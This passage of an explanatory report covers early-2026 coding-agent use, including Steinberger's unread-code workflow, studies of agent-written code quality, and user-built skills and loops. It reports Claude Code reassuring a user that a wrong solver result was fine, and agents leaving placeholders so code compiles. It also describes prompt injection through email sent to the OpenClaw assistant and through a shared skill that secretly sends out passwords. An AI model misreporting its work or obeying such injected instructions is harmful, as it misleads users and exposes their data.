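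On 4 January she posted a longer clarification, which The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team* (2026) summarises. She wrote that Google had built several versions of the system over the year, but each had trade-offs and none was clearly the best. Given the best ideas that had survived, a coding agent could produce a decent toy version in about an hour. Her version was not fit for real use, but it was a good starting point and its quality surprised her.

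The year and the hour therefore cover different work. The team spent the year finding out which designs worked, building several of them and arguing about the choice. Claude Code started after most of that was over, and built a small version of one design. Dogan probably couldn't have written the same three paragraphs a year earlier. It would be fairer to compare the hour with the time she would have needed to write the toy version by hand in January 2026, with what she knew by then. That might be several days or a few weeks. Finishing in an hour would still be a remarkable saving, but much less than a year of a Google team's work.

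She made much the same point, writing that it takes years to learn which ideas hold up in a product, but that using that knowledge to build the product again had become "totally trivial." Teams often live with a flawed first version for years when rebuilding it would take too much work. If rebuilding is easy, they can replace that version and leave its accumulated baggage behind.

She reported that, besides writing code quickly, Claude Code gave her some good recommendations about design choices, which her prompt had not covered in depth. As an expert in the field, she was well placed to judge them, and as a Google employee, she had no commercial reason to flatter Anthropic. She advised sceptics to try an agent on something complex in a field they already know well, where they can judge the result.

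### Free time and doubled limits

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the real catalyst was the winter holiday. She told Axios for *Anthropic's "infinite vibe coding machine"* on 7 January that the new models were a noticeable improvement but not a huge change, and that people had extra time over the break to set Claude up and experiment. The dates support her, because a surge caused by the model alone would probably have started in early December.

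Solmaz (2026), in *Entries for January 3, 2026*, wrote that agents suit a long holiday because people with jobs then have time to immerse themselves in a project. They lack that time for the daily puzzles of Advent of Code, a December tradition among programmers, because the puzzles fall in working weeks. In a free week, he produced 75,000 lines of code for a video editor that runs on computers and phones. The editor cut the time he needed to make one video from an hour to five minutes. He built it with Codex, so the holiday effect was not limited to Anthropic's product.

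Anthropic and OpenAI also raised their usage limits over the holiday. From 25 to 31 December, Anthropic doubled the five-hour and weekly limits for individual Pro and Max subscribers, including anyone who joined that week. It also reset everyone's weekly usage at the start, according to its *Holiday 2025 Usage Promotion* (2025). OpenAI doubled the limits for Codex until 1 January, as Geo News reported in *AI coding assistant Codex and Claude's usage limits increased amid Christmas holiday*. The higher limits help explain why people ran such ambitious experiments that week, but not why they talked more about Claude Code than about Codex.

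Then the limits went back to normal, and developers complained that they were running out within minutes or hours on fairly light work. Some calculated from their log files that their allowance had shrunk by tens of percent. Techzine's *Claude developers concerned about usage limits* reports that Anthropic denied tightening the limits and said it had temporarily given subscribers computing power that business customers were not using over the holidays.

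This explains many of the complaints, since a return to normal felt like a cut of half to anyone used to the doubled limits. But some complaints came from business accounts, which had lost no bonus because Anthropic had excluded its Team and Enterprise plans from the promotion. Other users suspected that a recent version of Claude Code was wasting tokens, and some found that an older version helped. Anthropic investigated and had found no structural error by the time Techzine reported on it. The display that showed subscribers their limits also failed for about ten hours from the evening of 7 January, according to Anthropic's status page.

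Even the normal limits were generous for the price. Thorsten Ball, who works on the rival coding agent Amp, wrote after his first week back that many people had only just realised that the largest Max plan's $200 a month did not cover the real cost of their tokens. He considered the plan heavily subsidised. As a competitor he had reason to stress this, but the holiday reports did come from people who hardly had to think about the cost of another attempt.

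### Where the agents failed

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who built poker programs for six years as a doctoral student, used the break to make a poker solver, a program that calculates the best way to play a hand. It covered only the river, the last round of betting in Texas hold'em. Codex wrote all of the published version, and Brown made another with Claude Code to compare.

As a sanity check, Brown asked Claude Code how much a player who has put $100 in the pot and always folds would win or lose on average. The answer has to be a loss of exactly $100, whatever the cards, but Claude Code reported that its algorithm gave -$93. Brown said this was strange, hoping the agent would realise there was a bug. It reassured him that $93 was close to $100, so the result was probably fine.

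The program was handling "blockers" wrongly. A card in one player's hand cannot also be in the opponent's, so a solver has to rule out every opposing hand that contains it. With five cards face up, the other 47 can make 1,081 two-card hands, but the opponent can have only 990 of them once a player holds two of those cards. A program that averaged over all 1,081 and counted the impossible ones as zero would come out about 8% short, at roughly -$92. Brown did not publish the exact mistake, but one of this kind would produce an error of about the right size. It would also distort every other number the solver produced, and those would be harder to check in one's head.

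Claude Code acknowledged the problem only when Brown asked specifically about blockers. Codex was not much better and had different bugs. Neither could build the graphical interface he wanted after a dozen rounds of corrections, and neither told him that the request might be difficult. Neither found a new algorithm, but he had not expected them to. Codex did well at rewriting the solver for speed, and its version was six times faster than Claude Code's. Brown wrote that he got through the bugs because he is an expert, and he doubted that many other people could have made this solver with AI tools.

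A commenter on LessWrong had a worse time trying to build a note-taking program from scratch. He had heard that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code could do anything. He worked with it on a detailed specification, an architecture and a step-by-step plan, told it to write tests first, and encouraged it to ask him questions. Then he tried giving it only a short list of features and letting it decide how to build them. In his experience, it could implement moderately difficult features with a lot of hand-holding, but it "can't autonomously code its way out of a wet paper bag". He noticed basically no change since August.

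Another programmer, who worked on a million-line program, replied that Opus 4.5 had made agents worth using for 80% to 90% of his changes. The two disagreed less than it first seemed. The second programmer mostly had the agent rework existing code, for instance adding a setting in one place and updating the dozens of other places that depended on it. He still designed the system himself and would not leave the agent on "a loose leash". The first programmer replied that existing code specifies exactly what the agent should do, whereas a description in ordinary language does not. He thought a description precise enough to work from would already be more or less a program.

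Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, used Claude Code and Opus 4.5 to extend a browser tool for publishing it. The tool builds the table of contents, fixes links and copies posts from one site to another. He had made the basic parts earlier with Cursor and older models, reading and repairing much of the code himself, but then got stuck, and he got stuck again with Google's Gemini 3. With Claude Code and Opus 4.5, new features usually worked on the first or second try. He estimated that the tool saved him about ten minutes a day, but said that for the time being he was publishing less than before because he was spending so long on setting things up.

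His attempt to recreate his old system for predicting sports results failed. Claude Code quickly found and downloaded the data, which used to take a lot of work, and soon had a version that kind of worked. Then enough different things went wrong that he gave up on building it just by describing it. He concluded that betting was too adversarial and too sensitive to mistakes. He planned to find the original program on an old computer and have Claude start from that.

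When the browser tool breaks a link, Mowshowitz can see it and say so. A prediction model with a subtle error still produces plausible predictions, and its owner may learn of the error only by losing money to people with better predictions. Brown's solver had the same weakness. Orosz, by contrast, had tests for all his business rules. For one of Willison's holiday projects, a Python program that runs JavaScript code, Claude Code could check its work against a large set of existing tests written by someone else. The project took about 15 hours over a couple of days, with only occasional prompting, and the program worked better than he expected.

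### Why success is over-represented

People tend to post about results that astonish them, and an agent's failure to build a note-taking program is less astonishing than a success. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 programmers tried Claude Code over the break and 300 had a striking success. If one in five of those 300 wrote about it, but only one in fifty of the others did, readers would see 60 success stories and 14 disappointments. More than 80% of the posts would be enthusiastic, although only 30% of the users had a striking success. Even a modest difference in posting rates would make the results look better than they were.

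The LessWrong commenter guessed that the enthusiasts were all using the agent for a narrow range of tasks it happened to be good at, while everyone else assumed that they lacked the skill and kept quiet. Karpathy's post would have encouraged that assumption, since he had described his own failure to get the tenfold boost as a "skill issue". When Brown published his mixed results, one reader who used coding assistants quite a bit thanked him, saying that the claims on X had made them feel that they were "going crazy and falling behind badly".

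Many of the people who did write had something to sell. Cherny makes Claude Code, Ball makes a competing agent, and Ubl's company hosts websites that people build with such tools. Dan Shipper, who told Axios that one engineer could now do the work of four or five, runs a subscription business about AI. Orosz acknowledged the problem and pointed to two well-known programmers with no tie to any vendor, David Heinemeier Hansson and Adam Wathan, who had reached similar conclusions. Their agreement addresses the concern about self-interest but doesn't show that the group was typical. The AI Daily Brief described the people it quoted as among the most proficient AI users in the world, and took their shock as a sign of how much the tools had improved. Their proficiency is also a reason not to expect the same results from an average programmer.

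The choice of work helped too. On holiday, people could pick any project they liked and drop it at any time. Most chose something new and small, with no existing code to understand and no customers. Professional programmers spend much of their time on larger, older code that customers rely on. Jean-François Puget, who works on machine learning at Nvidia, tested Claude Code and concluded that it was most valuable in the areas its user knew best. He considered any other use vibe coding, which he thought fine for personal projects but not for products. Willison wrote in May, in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), that some people, himself included, had become "a little bit over-excited" over the break.

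Failures that nobody notices are harder to allow for. If someone who knew nothing about poker had built Brown's solver and received the answer of -$93 with a friendly reassurance, they would very likely have announced that it worked. Most of the January reports appeared within days of the work, before such bugs had time to show.

But selection cannot easily explain why people changed their minds, because the same biases would have applied to posts about successes with Sonnet 4.5 in October. Free time and doubled limits account for some of the difference, so the most informative reports are those in which one person gave an old and a new model the same task. Mowshowitz's browser tool comes close to that. The programmer with the million-line program provides a better comparison. He had kept a test task for some time, which was to convert about 2,000 lines of tests from one framework to another.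 Opus 4.5 managed it after he showed it an example and corrected some lazy work in the first 300 lines. Sonnet 4.5 had left more bugs, cost about the same and taken three times as long.

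## Programming without reading the code: Peter Steinberger's essay and its critics

Gergely Orosz reviewed the code that AI wrote for his business over the break before he released it, but Peter Steinberger had largely stopped reviewing AI-written code. "Most code I don't read," he wrote in *Shipping at Inference-Speed*, a late December 2025 essay on his blog. He watched the agent's work scroll past, sometimes looked at key parts, and relied on knowing where each component was and how the system fitted together.

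Steinberger was an experienced programmer. According to Stellar Moments' *Peter Steinberger* (2026), he had founded PSPDFKit, whose PDF software runs on more than a billion devices, then burned out, sold his shares and left the industry for three years. After his return, he made more than 6,600 commits in January 2026 alone, according to the episode description in Mofibo's *The creator of Clawd*. That is over 200 a day, or one every four or five minutes of a sixteen-hour day. Boris Cherny's much-quoted December rate was about a thirteenth of that. Commits vary too much in size to measure output, but nobody could review changes properly at that rate.

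### A workflow built around the agent

Steinberger wrote that the main limits on how much software he could make were now inference time, meaning the time a trained model takes to run, and hard thinking. He believed most software doesn't need hard thinking, because a typical app takes data in one form, perhaps stores it, and shows it to the user in another. He still thought hard about which outside libraries to depend on, what to run on the server, and how data should flow between the parts. Before choosing a library, he considered whether anyone still maintained it and whether it was popular enough for the model's training data to cover it well.

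Steinberger started every project as a command-line program, whatever the finished product would be, because an agent can run one and check the output itself. For instance, he had long wanted a Chrome extension that summarised YouTube videos. He first built a command-line tool that turned videos and other material into text and had a model summarise it. Once that worked well, he built the whole extension in a day.

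Steinberger usually worked on three to eight projects at once, one of them large and the rest needing little attention. While Codex was busy, he queued his next ideas. He didn't write complete specifications, because he found out what he wanted by trying each version. If he disliked a result, he asked for a change instead of restoring the old code. He committed directly to the main branch, the official copy of a project. Teams usually put a change on a separate branch first so that someone can review it. As he wrote the essay, agents were reorganising four of his projects, each a job of one or two hours.

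Steinberger designed his codebases for agents. "I don't design codebases to be easy to navigate for me," he wrote. He kept notes on each part of a larger project in a folder and had the agent read the relevant ones as it worked. He had taken up the programming language Go, which he had never considered before, because agents wrote it well and its simple type system made automatic checks fast. When he had already solved a problem in another project, he pointed the agent to that project's folder and told it to do the same in the new one.

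His main example was VibeTunnel, a program for using a terminal from another device, such as a phone. He had spent two months on it earlier in 2025 and had tried then to have AI models rewrite a core part in a different language. They failed in Rust, Go and Zig, and he shelved the rewrite because finishing it would have taken a lot of manual work. In December he gave Codex a two-sentence prompt to convert the whole forwarding system to Zig. Codex ran for more than five hours, through several compactions, and produced a working conversion on the first attempt.

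Older and newer models attempted much the same task here, but the task suited an agent because there was existing code to work from and the owner knew the program well. Steinberger did not report how he tested the conversion.

### Codex for code, Opus for other work

Steinberger's essay appeared during the excitement about Claude Code, but for programming he mainly credited OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.2. He joked that he was writing a marketing pitch for OpenAI. He said his habits changed with GPT-5, and he called the step from there to GPT-5.2 "massive". Before GPT-5.2, his agents often got stuck, and he had built a tool that let them consult GPT-5 Pro, a slower and stronger model. With GPT-5.2, he needed the tool a few times a week instead of several times a day.

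Steinberger thought the main difference was how much the models read before they started. Codex sometimes read files silently for ten or fifteen minutes, which annoyed him but made it more likely to fix the right thing. Opus started sooner, and he found it great for small edits but weaker on large features and reorganisations because it often missed parts of a file. Codex could take four times as long on a comparable task, but he often finished sooner with it because he did not have to "fix the fix". He also got about five times as much done in one Codex session before the context became a problem.

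He preferred Opus as a general-purpose model. He used it for most of his computer automation and to run his personal assistant, Clawd, which he said would be half as much fun on GPT-5.

The comparison is Steinberger's impression, and part of it may have been out of date, because he had already moved away from Claude Code and the only version of Opus he named was 4.0. Codex was cleaning up that version's "crimes" as he wrote. Noam Brown had both agents build the same poker solver and found bugs in both. But the essay shows that Steinberger's way of working did not depend on Claude Code or on Anthropic's model.

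### Whether one must write code to judge it

Steinberger wrote that he "couldn't disagree more" with an argument from a few weeks earlier that programmers have to write code to feel problems in its architecture, meaning how a program is divided into parts and how those parts depend on one another. After enough time with agents, he wrote, he knew how long a task should take, and he became suspicious when Codex failed to solve one in a single attempt. If prompts started taking too long, or he saw something ugly go by, he had the agent clean up straight away.

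Mario Zechner, a developer and coach, gave the fullest reply in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (2026). He accepted that people make the same small errors as agents, such as writing a useless function or duplicating existing code, but argued that a person can make only so many in a day and eventually suffers enough from them to tidy up. Agents add thousands of lines in hours without feeling that discomfort. By the time the owner notices that new features have become hard to add, the mess may be too big for the agents to repair. He wrote that two people with agents could reach in weeks the complexity that large companies take years to build up. He recommended using agents for limited tasks whose results the agents could check themselves, and writing by hand anything that defines the system's overall shape.

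If Zechner is right, Steinberger's warning sign comes too late. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) tested a similar claim. It used six pairs of programs. The two versions in each pair behaved the same, but one had roughly 4 to 45 times as many rule violations per thousand lines. Claude Code, running the later model Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. It passed as many tests on the messy code as on the clean code, but on the clean code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often.

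If time rises in line with tokens, a job that takes an hour on clean code would take about five minutes longer on messy code. Few people would notice that, especially as token use varies a lot between identical runs. But the clean and messy versions in each pair had the same architecture by design, so the result applies to untidy code and doesn't show whether a badly divided program would slow an agent more. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the code checker they used, though their main finding, that messy code did not lower the pass rate, does little to promote it.

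Others defended writing code as a way to find out what to build. In *joy and curiosity 76*, Thorsten Ball described typing out a list of clients and then wondering whether the program should allow more than one. He called this one of several ways to discover such questions. Steinberger discovered his by using each version of the program. Using the program works well for finding problems a user can see, but he would learn that two clients interfere with each other only if he happened to connect two.

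*write code* (2026), a programmer's blog post from July, grants that agents may code as well as people. The programmer still found it useful to write code now and then, because reading an agent's changes didn't hold the attention well enough to understand a system. A teacher at Imperial College London made a related point about students in *on the topic of ending uncreating and ai agents*, writing that software engineers are becoming architects but that nobody can be an architect without laying bricks first. Steinberger had written a lot of code himself before he stopped, so his success doesn't show that a beginner could skip that stage.

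### Code that nobody has read

Burke Holland, a developer advocate at Microsoft, went further than Steinberger in *Opus 4.5 is Going to Change Everything* (5 January 2026). He had used Opus 4.5 to build a Windows tool for converting images, a screen recorder with a video editor, a mobile app that captions photos and schedules Facebook posts, and an order tracker that plans delivery routes. Some of the code was in Swift, a language he didn't know. He wrote that he was "genuinely not sure" whether a person needed to review such code.

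Holland told the agent to write for the next model instead of for a human reader. He asked for flat, explicit code with few abstractions, in modules that a model could throw away and generate again. In separate prompts, he had the model look for security holes and for code worth reorganising. But a model that reviews its own work may miss the same things twice, and Holland was only 80% confident in the security of his apps. That might be enough for an image converter on his own computer, but it is low for an app that can post to someone's Facebook account.

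Steinberger's position was more moderate than his slogan. He later told the podcaster Lex Fridman, as quoted in StationLM's *OpenClaw*, "I don't read the boring parts of code." He still made the design decisions but no longer checked most of the lines. Adam Tornhill, whom *November Inflection* quotes, wrote his last line of code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades of programming, but a programmer who directs agents can still read everything they produce. In a post collected in *LLMs and Software Development Roundup* (2026), David Heinemeier Hansson, one of the best-known converts, compared agents to a team that works by itself while he reviews the outcome.

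Programmers most need to understand code when something breaks. *Why I Don't Have Fun With Claude Code* (2026) is by a programmer who debugs problems for customers whose rules restrict what he can do on their systems. He wrote that even easy coding tasks built up the knowledge he needed for this, and that he did not want a vibe-coded operating system, bank or car. *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, an essay on the writer Cal Newport's website, describes an engineer who used Claude Code to generate features that crashed his company's product twice. His boss threatened to fire him if it happened again. The engineer knew he should review the code, but it is hard to understand code you didn't write, and under pressure to work ten times faster he found the review easy to skip.

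In the Hacker News thread about Steinberger's essay, several programmers doubted that his habits would carry over to other work. One looked through his public projects and found many small "demo" apps, the kind that agents write best. This commenter also suspected that AI training rewards code that visibly works, because security and ease of maintenance are much harder to score. Another, vidarh, had found that constantly correcting a model wasted time, since it often fixed its own mistakes before he finished typing a complaint. But he had also found that giving up all oversight led to architectural problems that took a lot of work to undo.

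Steinberger, who usually works alone, acknowledged that committing straight to the main branch would not work in a bigger team. Leaving code unread probably would not work there either. He could keep the design in his head because he had made every design decision, but a colleague who joined later would have only the code and the agent's notes. Bruno Borges, also quoted in the roundup, argued that the real bottleneck has always been coordination and shared understanding rather than writing code. Both still take effort when agents write the code.

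### What studies of agent-written code found

Several research groups have since measured the quality of such code. The simplest approach is to compare how projects change after adopting an AI tool with how projects without one change. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) did this for the code editor Cursor and found lasting increases of 30% in warnings from an automatic code checker and 42% in complexity, a score for how hard the code's logic is to follow. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found similar rises in complexity after projects adopted coding agents, 35% in those new to AI tools and 43% in those that already used an AI editor. It adjusted for the amount of code, so growth in code size alone does not explain these rises.

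Complexity rose less where people gave the agent better instructions. In *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), it rose by 53% in projects with only basic instruction files and by 27% in those with more developed ones. Teams that write careful instructions are probably careful in other ways too, so the files may explain only part of the difference.

Neither study of adoption found a significant increase in duplicated lines, which seems to contradict a common complaint about agents. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) suggests an explanation. It found that agents often ignore existing code and write new code that does the same job in different words. A checker that looks for repeated lines will miss these copies. People miss them too, since reviewers reacted to these pull requests positively or neutrally. If someone later fixes a bug in the original, the bug remains in the copy. Zechner blamed the way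 agents search, since they do not find all the code they could reuse in a large project.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems over time by running code checkers before and after 302,600 commits marked as coming from an AI tool. They found 484,366 new issues. About 89% were code smells, which are signs of poor style or structure rather than outright errors. Between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue, depending on the tool, so those commits must have averaged more than ten issues each. Of the issues they could track, 22.7% remained in the latest version of the code. The figures cover only AI-written commits, so they do not show whether people would have done better.

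*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests, from five commercial agents and comparable human contributors, through review and 90 days of maintenance. The agents' code had fewer signs of security problems than human code, and no agent's code needed more maintenance per line than human code. Maintainers reversed changes by the agent Codex half as often as human ones, and changes by another agent, Devin, 1.3 times as often. These results are encouraging for teams that review their agents' work, but they are weaker evidence for Steinberger's method. An agent that writes more lines for the same feature could also still create more maintenance overall.

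Two experiments tested more directly whether agents can keep building on their own code. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the contents of some functions from real projects and had an agent write replacements. They kept only the replacements that passed the same tests as the human original. The agent then had to make a further change to both the human version and its own. It did worse on its own code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3 to 8 points lower on its own code than on human code on three benchmarks, and 6 points higher on the fourth, which had only 16 usable tasks.

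Standard measures of code quality mostly failed to explain the gap. The clearest signals were small differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors. Tests often don't cover this, so two versions can pass the same tests and still behave differently when something unexpected happens.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), Pan, Zhang and colleagues tested newer models on sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, including Claude Code, attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code as the agent's own earlier changes had left it. The share of tasks solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when the agents started from their own code, and the gap grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. The table shows how often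 they solved the new task with all the earlier tests still passing.

| State of the agent's own code at the start | Attempts | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Some earlier tests fail | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| All earlier tests pass | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Almost all the damage came from the agent's own earlier mistakes, which it did not repair. In one case, Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, split some input into lines incorrectly. It reused the faulty logic in the next task and failed, although it had succeeded at the same task when it started from the developers' code. Where the agent's earlier work was correct, its code was as good a starting point as the developers'.

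Patel and colleagues, by contrast, found a drawback even in code that had passed its tests. The newer models may write better code, which could explain the difference. Task size could also explain it, since the typical change here was 17 lines, while Patel and colleagues found their largest gap on a benchmark with long changes across many files. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) reports worse results on tasks where agents have to make their own design decisions and then repeatedly extend their code. The agents' code grew more complex and repetitive, and did so faster than code in the human projects used for comparison. Better prompts improved the initial code but did not stop the decline.

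The evidence supports Steinberger on one important point. Untidy code seems to hinder agents less than wrong code does, and having the agent run and check its work is a sensible defence against wrong code. But Pan and colleagues hid their tests from the agents, and two thirds of the time the agents unknowingly left something broken. Someone who neither reads the code nor has a test for the broken part would not know either. When an agent did succeed on its own code, it used only about 3% more tokens than on the developers' code, so the time it took would have given little warning.

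These experiments did not test the critics' other concern, because an agent did all the later maintenance. Patel and colleagues considered testing how well people can build on agent-written code, but that would have required recruiting many developers.

### From Clawdis to OpenClaw

In the essay, Steinberger described his main project as Clawdis, an AI assistant with full access to his computers, messages, email, home automation and cameras. It could see and control his screen and set the temperature of his bed. He released it as open source, and within weeks it was far better known than the essay. By late January it was called Clawdbot, and he renamed it Moltbot the day before his interview with Orosz came out. Orosz's newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer, now lists it under a later name, OpenClaw. Fridman said it had taken the internet by storm by moving AI "from language to agency".

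The access that made the assistant useful also made it dangerous. Anyone who knew the owner's email address could send the assistant hidden instructions as often as they liked, and Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.5 had shown that an attacker with enough attempts will usually get through. A successful attack on a coding agent working in a dedicated folder might expose one project, but an attack on this assistant could let the attacker read the owner's private messages and reply in the owner's name.

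Steinberger's way of building software offered little protection against security holes. He could tell that the assistant worked by using it, but such holes usually don't show in normal use. People who ran the program on their own computers shared the risk from code he had not read. In an interview with OpenAI's Romain Huet that LongPort published in translation, Steinberger said he had brought in security experts. He said the realistic goal was to support the ways people used the assistant while making sure that nobody "falls through the floor".

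## Instructions, skills and loops that users built

In January 2026, many Claude Code users wrote rules for what the agent could do without asking, skills that prescribed a whole method of programming, scripts that restarted the agent all night, and programs that ran many agents at once. Peter Steinberger, by contrast, got most of his results with short prompts and few extras.

### Cherny's setup

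In early January, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described on X how he used it. Engineers spent the next week analysing the thread, according to VentureBeat's *The creator of Claude Code just revealed his workflow*. InfoQ's *Inside the Development Workflow of Claude Code's Creator* (2026) reports that he found the tool worked well without customisation. He ran five sessions in his terminal alongside another five to ten on Anthropic's website.

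Most of his changes gave the agent more access. He kept the permission prompts but approved common commands in advance if he knew they were safe, so the agent stopped to ask only about unusual ones. Claude also searched Slack and posted to it for him, queried a database to answer analytics questions, and fetched error logs. He kept the Slack connection's settings in a file alongside the code, so his colleagues had the same connection.

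How well pre-approval works depends on how carefully the user writes the rules. A January release of Claude Code added wildcards, which let one rule cover many commands. The example in the release notes approved any command containing "-h", which usually displays a program's help text. Read literally, that rule also covers a command to delete a folder called "my-home". Petr Baudis, another user, suggested allowing everything except commands that delete files, use the version-control program git or contact a web address. His rule stops far fewer harmless commands, but it would let an agent delete files with a short Python program.

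Cherny thought the most important step was to give Claude a way to verify its work, which he said makes the result two to three times better. For very long tasks, he either told the agent to have a second agent check the result or used a hook. A hook is a command that Claude Code runs at a fixed point, such as when the agent stops. It is more dependable than a written instruction because Claude Code runs it regardless of what the model does. In the online shop example, a hook could run every pricing test each time the agent stopped and send any failures back to the agent.

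He gave no measurements for the figure, and "quality" has no obvious unit. The advice itself fits Pan and colleagues' finding that agents did badly on their own earlier code mainly where they had broken something without detecting it.

### Superpowers and skill reloading

The programmer Jesse Vincent went much further with Superpowers, a set of skills for the whole development process. He released version 4 on 18 December 2025. The agent first asks the user questions until they agree on a design. It then writes a plan of tasks that take two to five minutes each, with exact file names, the complete code and a way to check each task. A new subagent carries out each task. One review checks the result against the specification, and another checks the quality of the code. At the end, the agent runs the tests and asks whether to merge the work, open a pull request, keep it or discard it.

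The skill's strictest rule is that the agent must write a test and watch it fail before writing the code. If the agent writes code first, it must delete that code. Lecture slides from UT Austin illustrate the reason with a program that should send a request only once. The new test fails because it counts three requests, which proves that it can detect the fault. When the test passes after a small change, the programmer knows that the change fixed the fault. If the programmer writes the test after the code, it may pass the first time without showing that it can detect a fault.

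These rules are only text, and the model may not follow them. In February, Vincent released a version meant to stop Claude from skipping the design phase. In March, he made the process lighter by reducing the rounds of review and using checklists instead of subagents to review specifications and plans. Anthropic's plugin page, *Superpowers*, shows just over a million installs.

Writing such skills became easier in January. Before then, users had to restart the session for changes to a skill to take effect. The same release that added wildcards made new and edited skills available immediately, so a user could have Claude write a skill, try it and correct it without restarting. The release also allowed a skill to run in a separate context, which keeps its intermediate steps out of the main session.

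### The Ralph Wiggum loop

Unlike Superpowers, which keeps a person involved at several points, the "Ralph Wiggum" loop needs no one once it is running. It is named after a dim but cheerful boy in *The Simpsons*. Geoffrey Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, reduced it to one line of code that starts Claude Code with a file of instructions, waits for it to finish, and starts it again with the same file, indefinitely. He published the technique in July 2025, but it went viral only in the last weeks of the year, according to *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026). Dex, who makes tools for coding agents, had been trying it since June.

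The loop works around the limited context window. Huntley had about 170,000 tokens and found that results got worse as the window filled. Each restart empties the window, but the specifications, a to-do list and the code remain in files. A session reads these, does one item from the list, updates the list and ends. Huntley insisted on one item per session and let the agent choose the most important one.

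With a stopping rule added, the loop looks like this:

```
repeat at most 50 times:
    start a new session with an empty context window
    give the agent these instructions:
        read the specifications and the to-do list
        do the most important unfinished item
        run the tests for it
        update the list and save the changes
        if nothing is left to do, write DONE
    wait until the agent stops
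    if its last message contains DONE, end the loop
```

Huntley's one-line version has neither the limit nor the check for DONE, so someone has to stop it by hand. Both come from a plugin that Anthropic released in December. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* explains that when the agent tries to stop, the plugin uses a hook to give it the original instructions again, until it writes an agreed phrase or reaches the limit. Dex objected that this misses the purpose of the technique, which is to divide the work among separate context windows. He also found that the plugin was hard to switch off and failed in cryptic ways unless he disabled all permission prompts.

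If the agent never writes the exact phrase that stops the loop, new sessions keep running after the work is finished, and the user keeps paying for them. *Ralph Wiggum Plugin*, a copy of the plugin's instructions, advises users to rely on the session limit as their main protection. If each session takes 40 steps and the model reads 100,000 tokens of stored text at each step, a session costs about $2 at Opus 4.5's prices, before any output. A limit of 50 sessions would then keep the reading cost to about $100.

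The agent may also write DONE too early. If a job needs 20 sessions and there is a 5% chance of this at the end of each of the first 19, the chance of reaching the twentieth is 0.95 to the power of 19, or about 38%. Relying on the agent to report that it has finished is therefore riskiest for long jobs, which are the ones people most want a loop for. Ending the loop only when a set of tests passes is safer, as long as the tests cover the whole job. Huntley's endless version avoids stopping early but can run too long, which he called "overbaking". Dex recalls that a loop left running might add something as odd as post-quantum cryptography, a defence against future quantum computers.

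Most of the failures Huntley described were in the agent's work. It would search for an existing feature, miss it, and write it again. It left placeholders instead of real code because they were enough to make the program compile. Some mornings he found that the program no longer compiled, and he had to decide whether to go back to an earlier version or write new instructions to fix it. Once, error messages filled Claude's context window, and he had Google's Gemini write a repair plan. His own mistakes also multiplied. He had defined one keyword in two contradictory ways and didn't notice for a month.

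Huntley responded to each failure by adding an instruction, such as to search the code before assuming something is missing. He also had the agent run tests after every change, and called anything that automatically rejects bad code "back pressure". With these methods, the loop produced Cursed, a programming language with its own standard library and a compiler written in Cursed. Huntley claimed that Ralph could replace most outsourced work on new projects, but one experimental language is weak evidence for that.

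Dex had mixed results with loops. He had one write specifications for a productivity app from half a page of notes and another build the app. He read neither the specifications nor the code, and the app was bad because the specifications were far from what he wanted. In another test, he spent an hour on a document of coding standards, working with an experienced engineer for half that time. A loop then took six hours to reorganise a messy program to match the document. His colleagues mostly liked the result, but other people had changed the same code in the meantime, and the team never merged it. Afterwards the team ran such a loop once a night and merged one small improvement each morning.

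### Gas Town

Huntley used a single main process because he thought that a group of unpredictable agents talking to one another would be "a red hot mess". Steve Yegge, a programmer and blogger, tried to organise such a group with Gas Town, which he announced on 1 January 2026. Today in Tabs' *All Gas Town, No Brakes Town* quotes him saying that it helps with "the tedium of running lots of Claude Code instances", where work gets lost and it is hard to tell which agent is doing what.

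Gas Town gives each agent a role. A user who had spent about 15 hours with it described the roles in *Welcome to Gas Town*, a Hacker News thread started by gmays. The "mayor" is in charge, the "deacon" runs operations, and the "witness" keeps track of what is true. Many other agents write code in parallel. A single agent merges their work, which addresses the problem of two agents changing the same lines in different ways.

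In *How to think about Gas Town*, Klabnik traced the design to Erlang, a programming language with a strong record in systems that must keep running. An Erlang program consists of many small processes that send messages to one another's mailboxes, and supervisors restart any that fail. Klabnik called this a solid base but was unsure whether it would work for agents. Unlike an Erlang process, which runs the same code after a restart, a restarted agent may misunderstand its task in a new way.

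Yegge wrote that "most work gets done; some work gets lost," in a passage quoted in another copy of the thread. Losing some work may be acceptable in an experiment that agents can redo cheaply, but hardly in a payment system. In *Gas town*, benn called Yegge's system an art project that used AI in the most aggressive and expensive way possible.

### Hidden instructions in shared skills

People soon installed skills and instruction files that strangers had written. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that Skills.sh, a website for sharing skills, listed more than 90,000 in early 2026 and more than 1.55 million by September. A skill can contain programs as well as text, and the agent runs them with whatever access its user has given it.

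Suppose someone installs a skill for making invoices. A line deep in its instructions tells the agent to run an attached program "to check the fonts". The program sends the user's saved passwords to a stranger, and the invoices still look perfect. This is prompt injection, but it is harder to resist than a hidden line on a web page, because an agent can learn to distrust commands on web pages, but the purpose of a skill is to give it commands.

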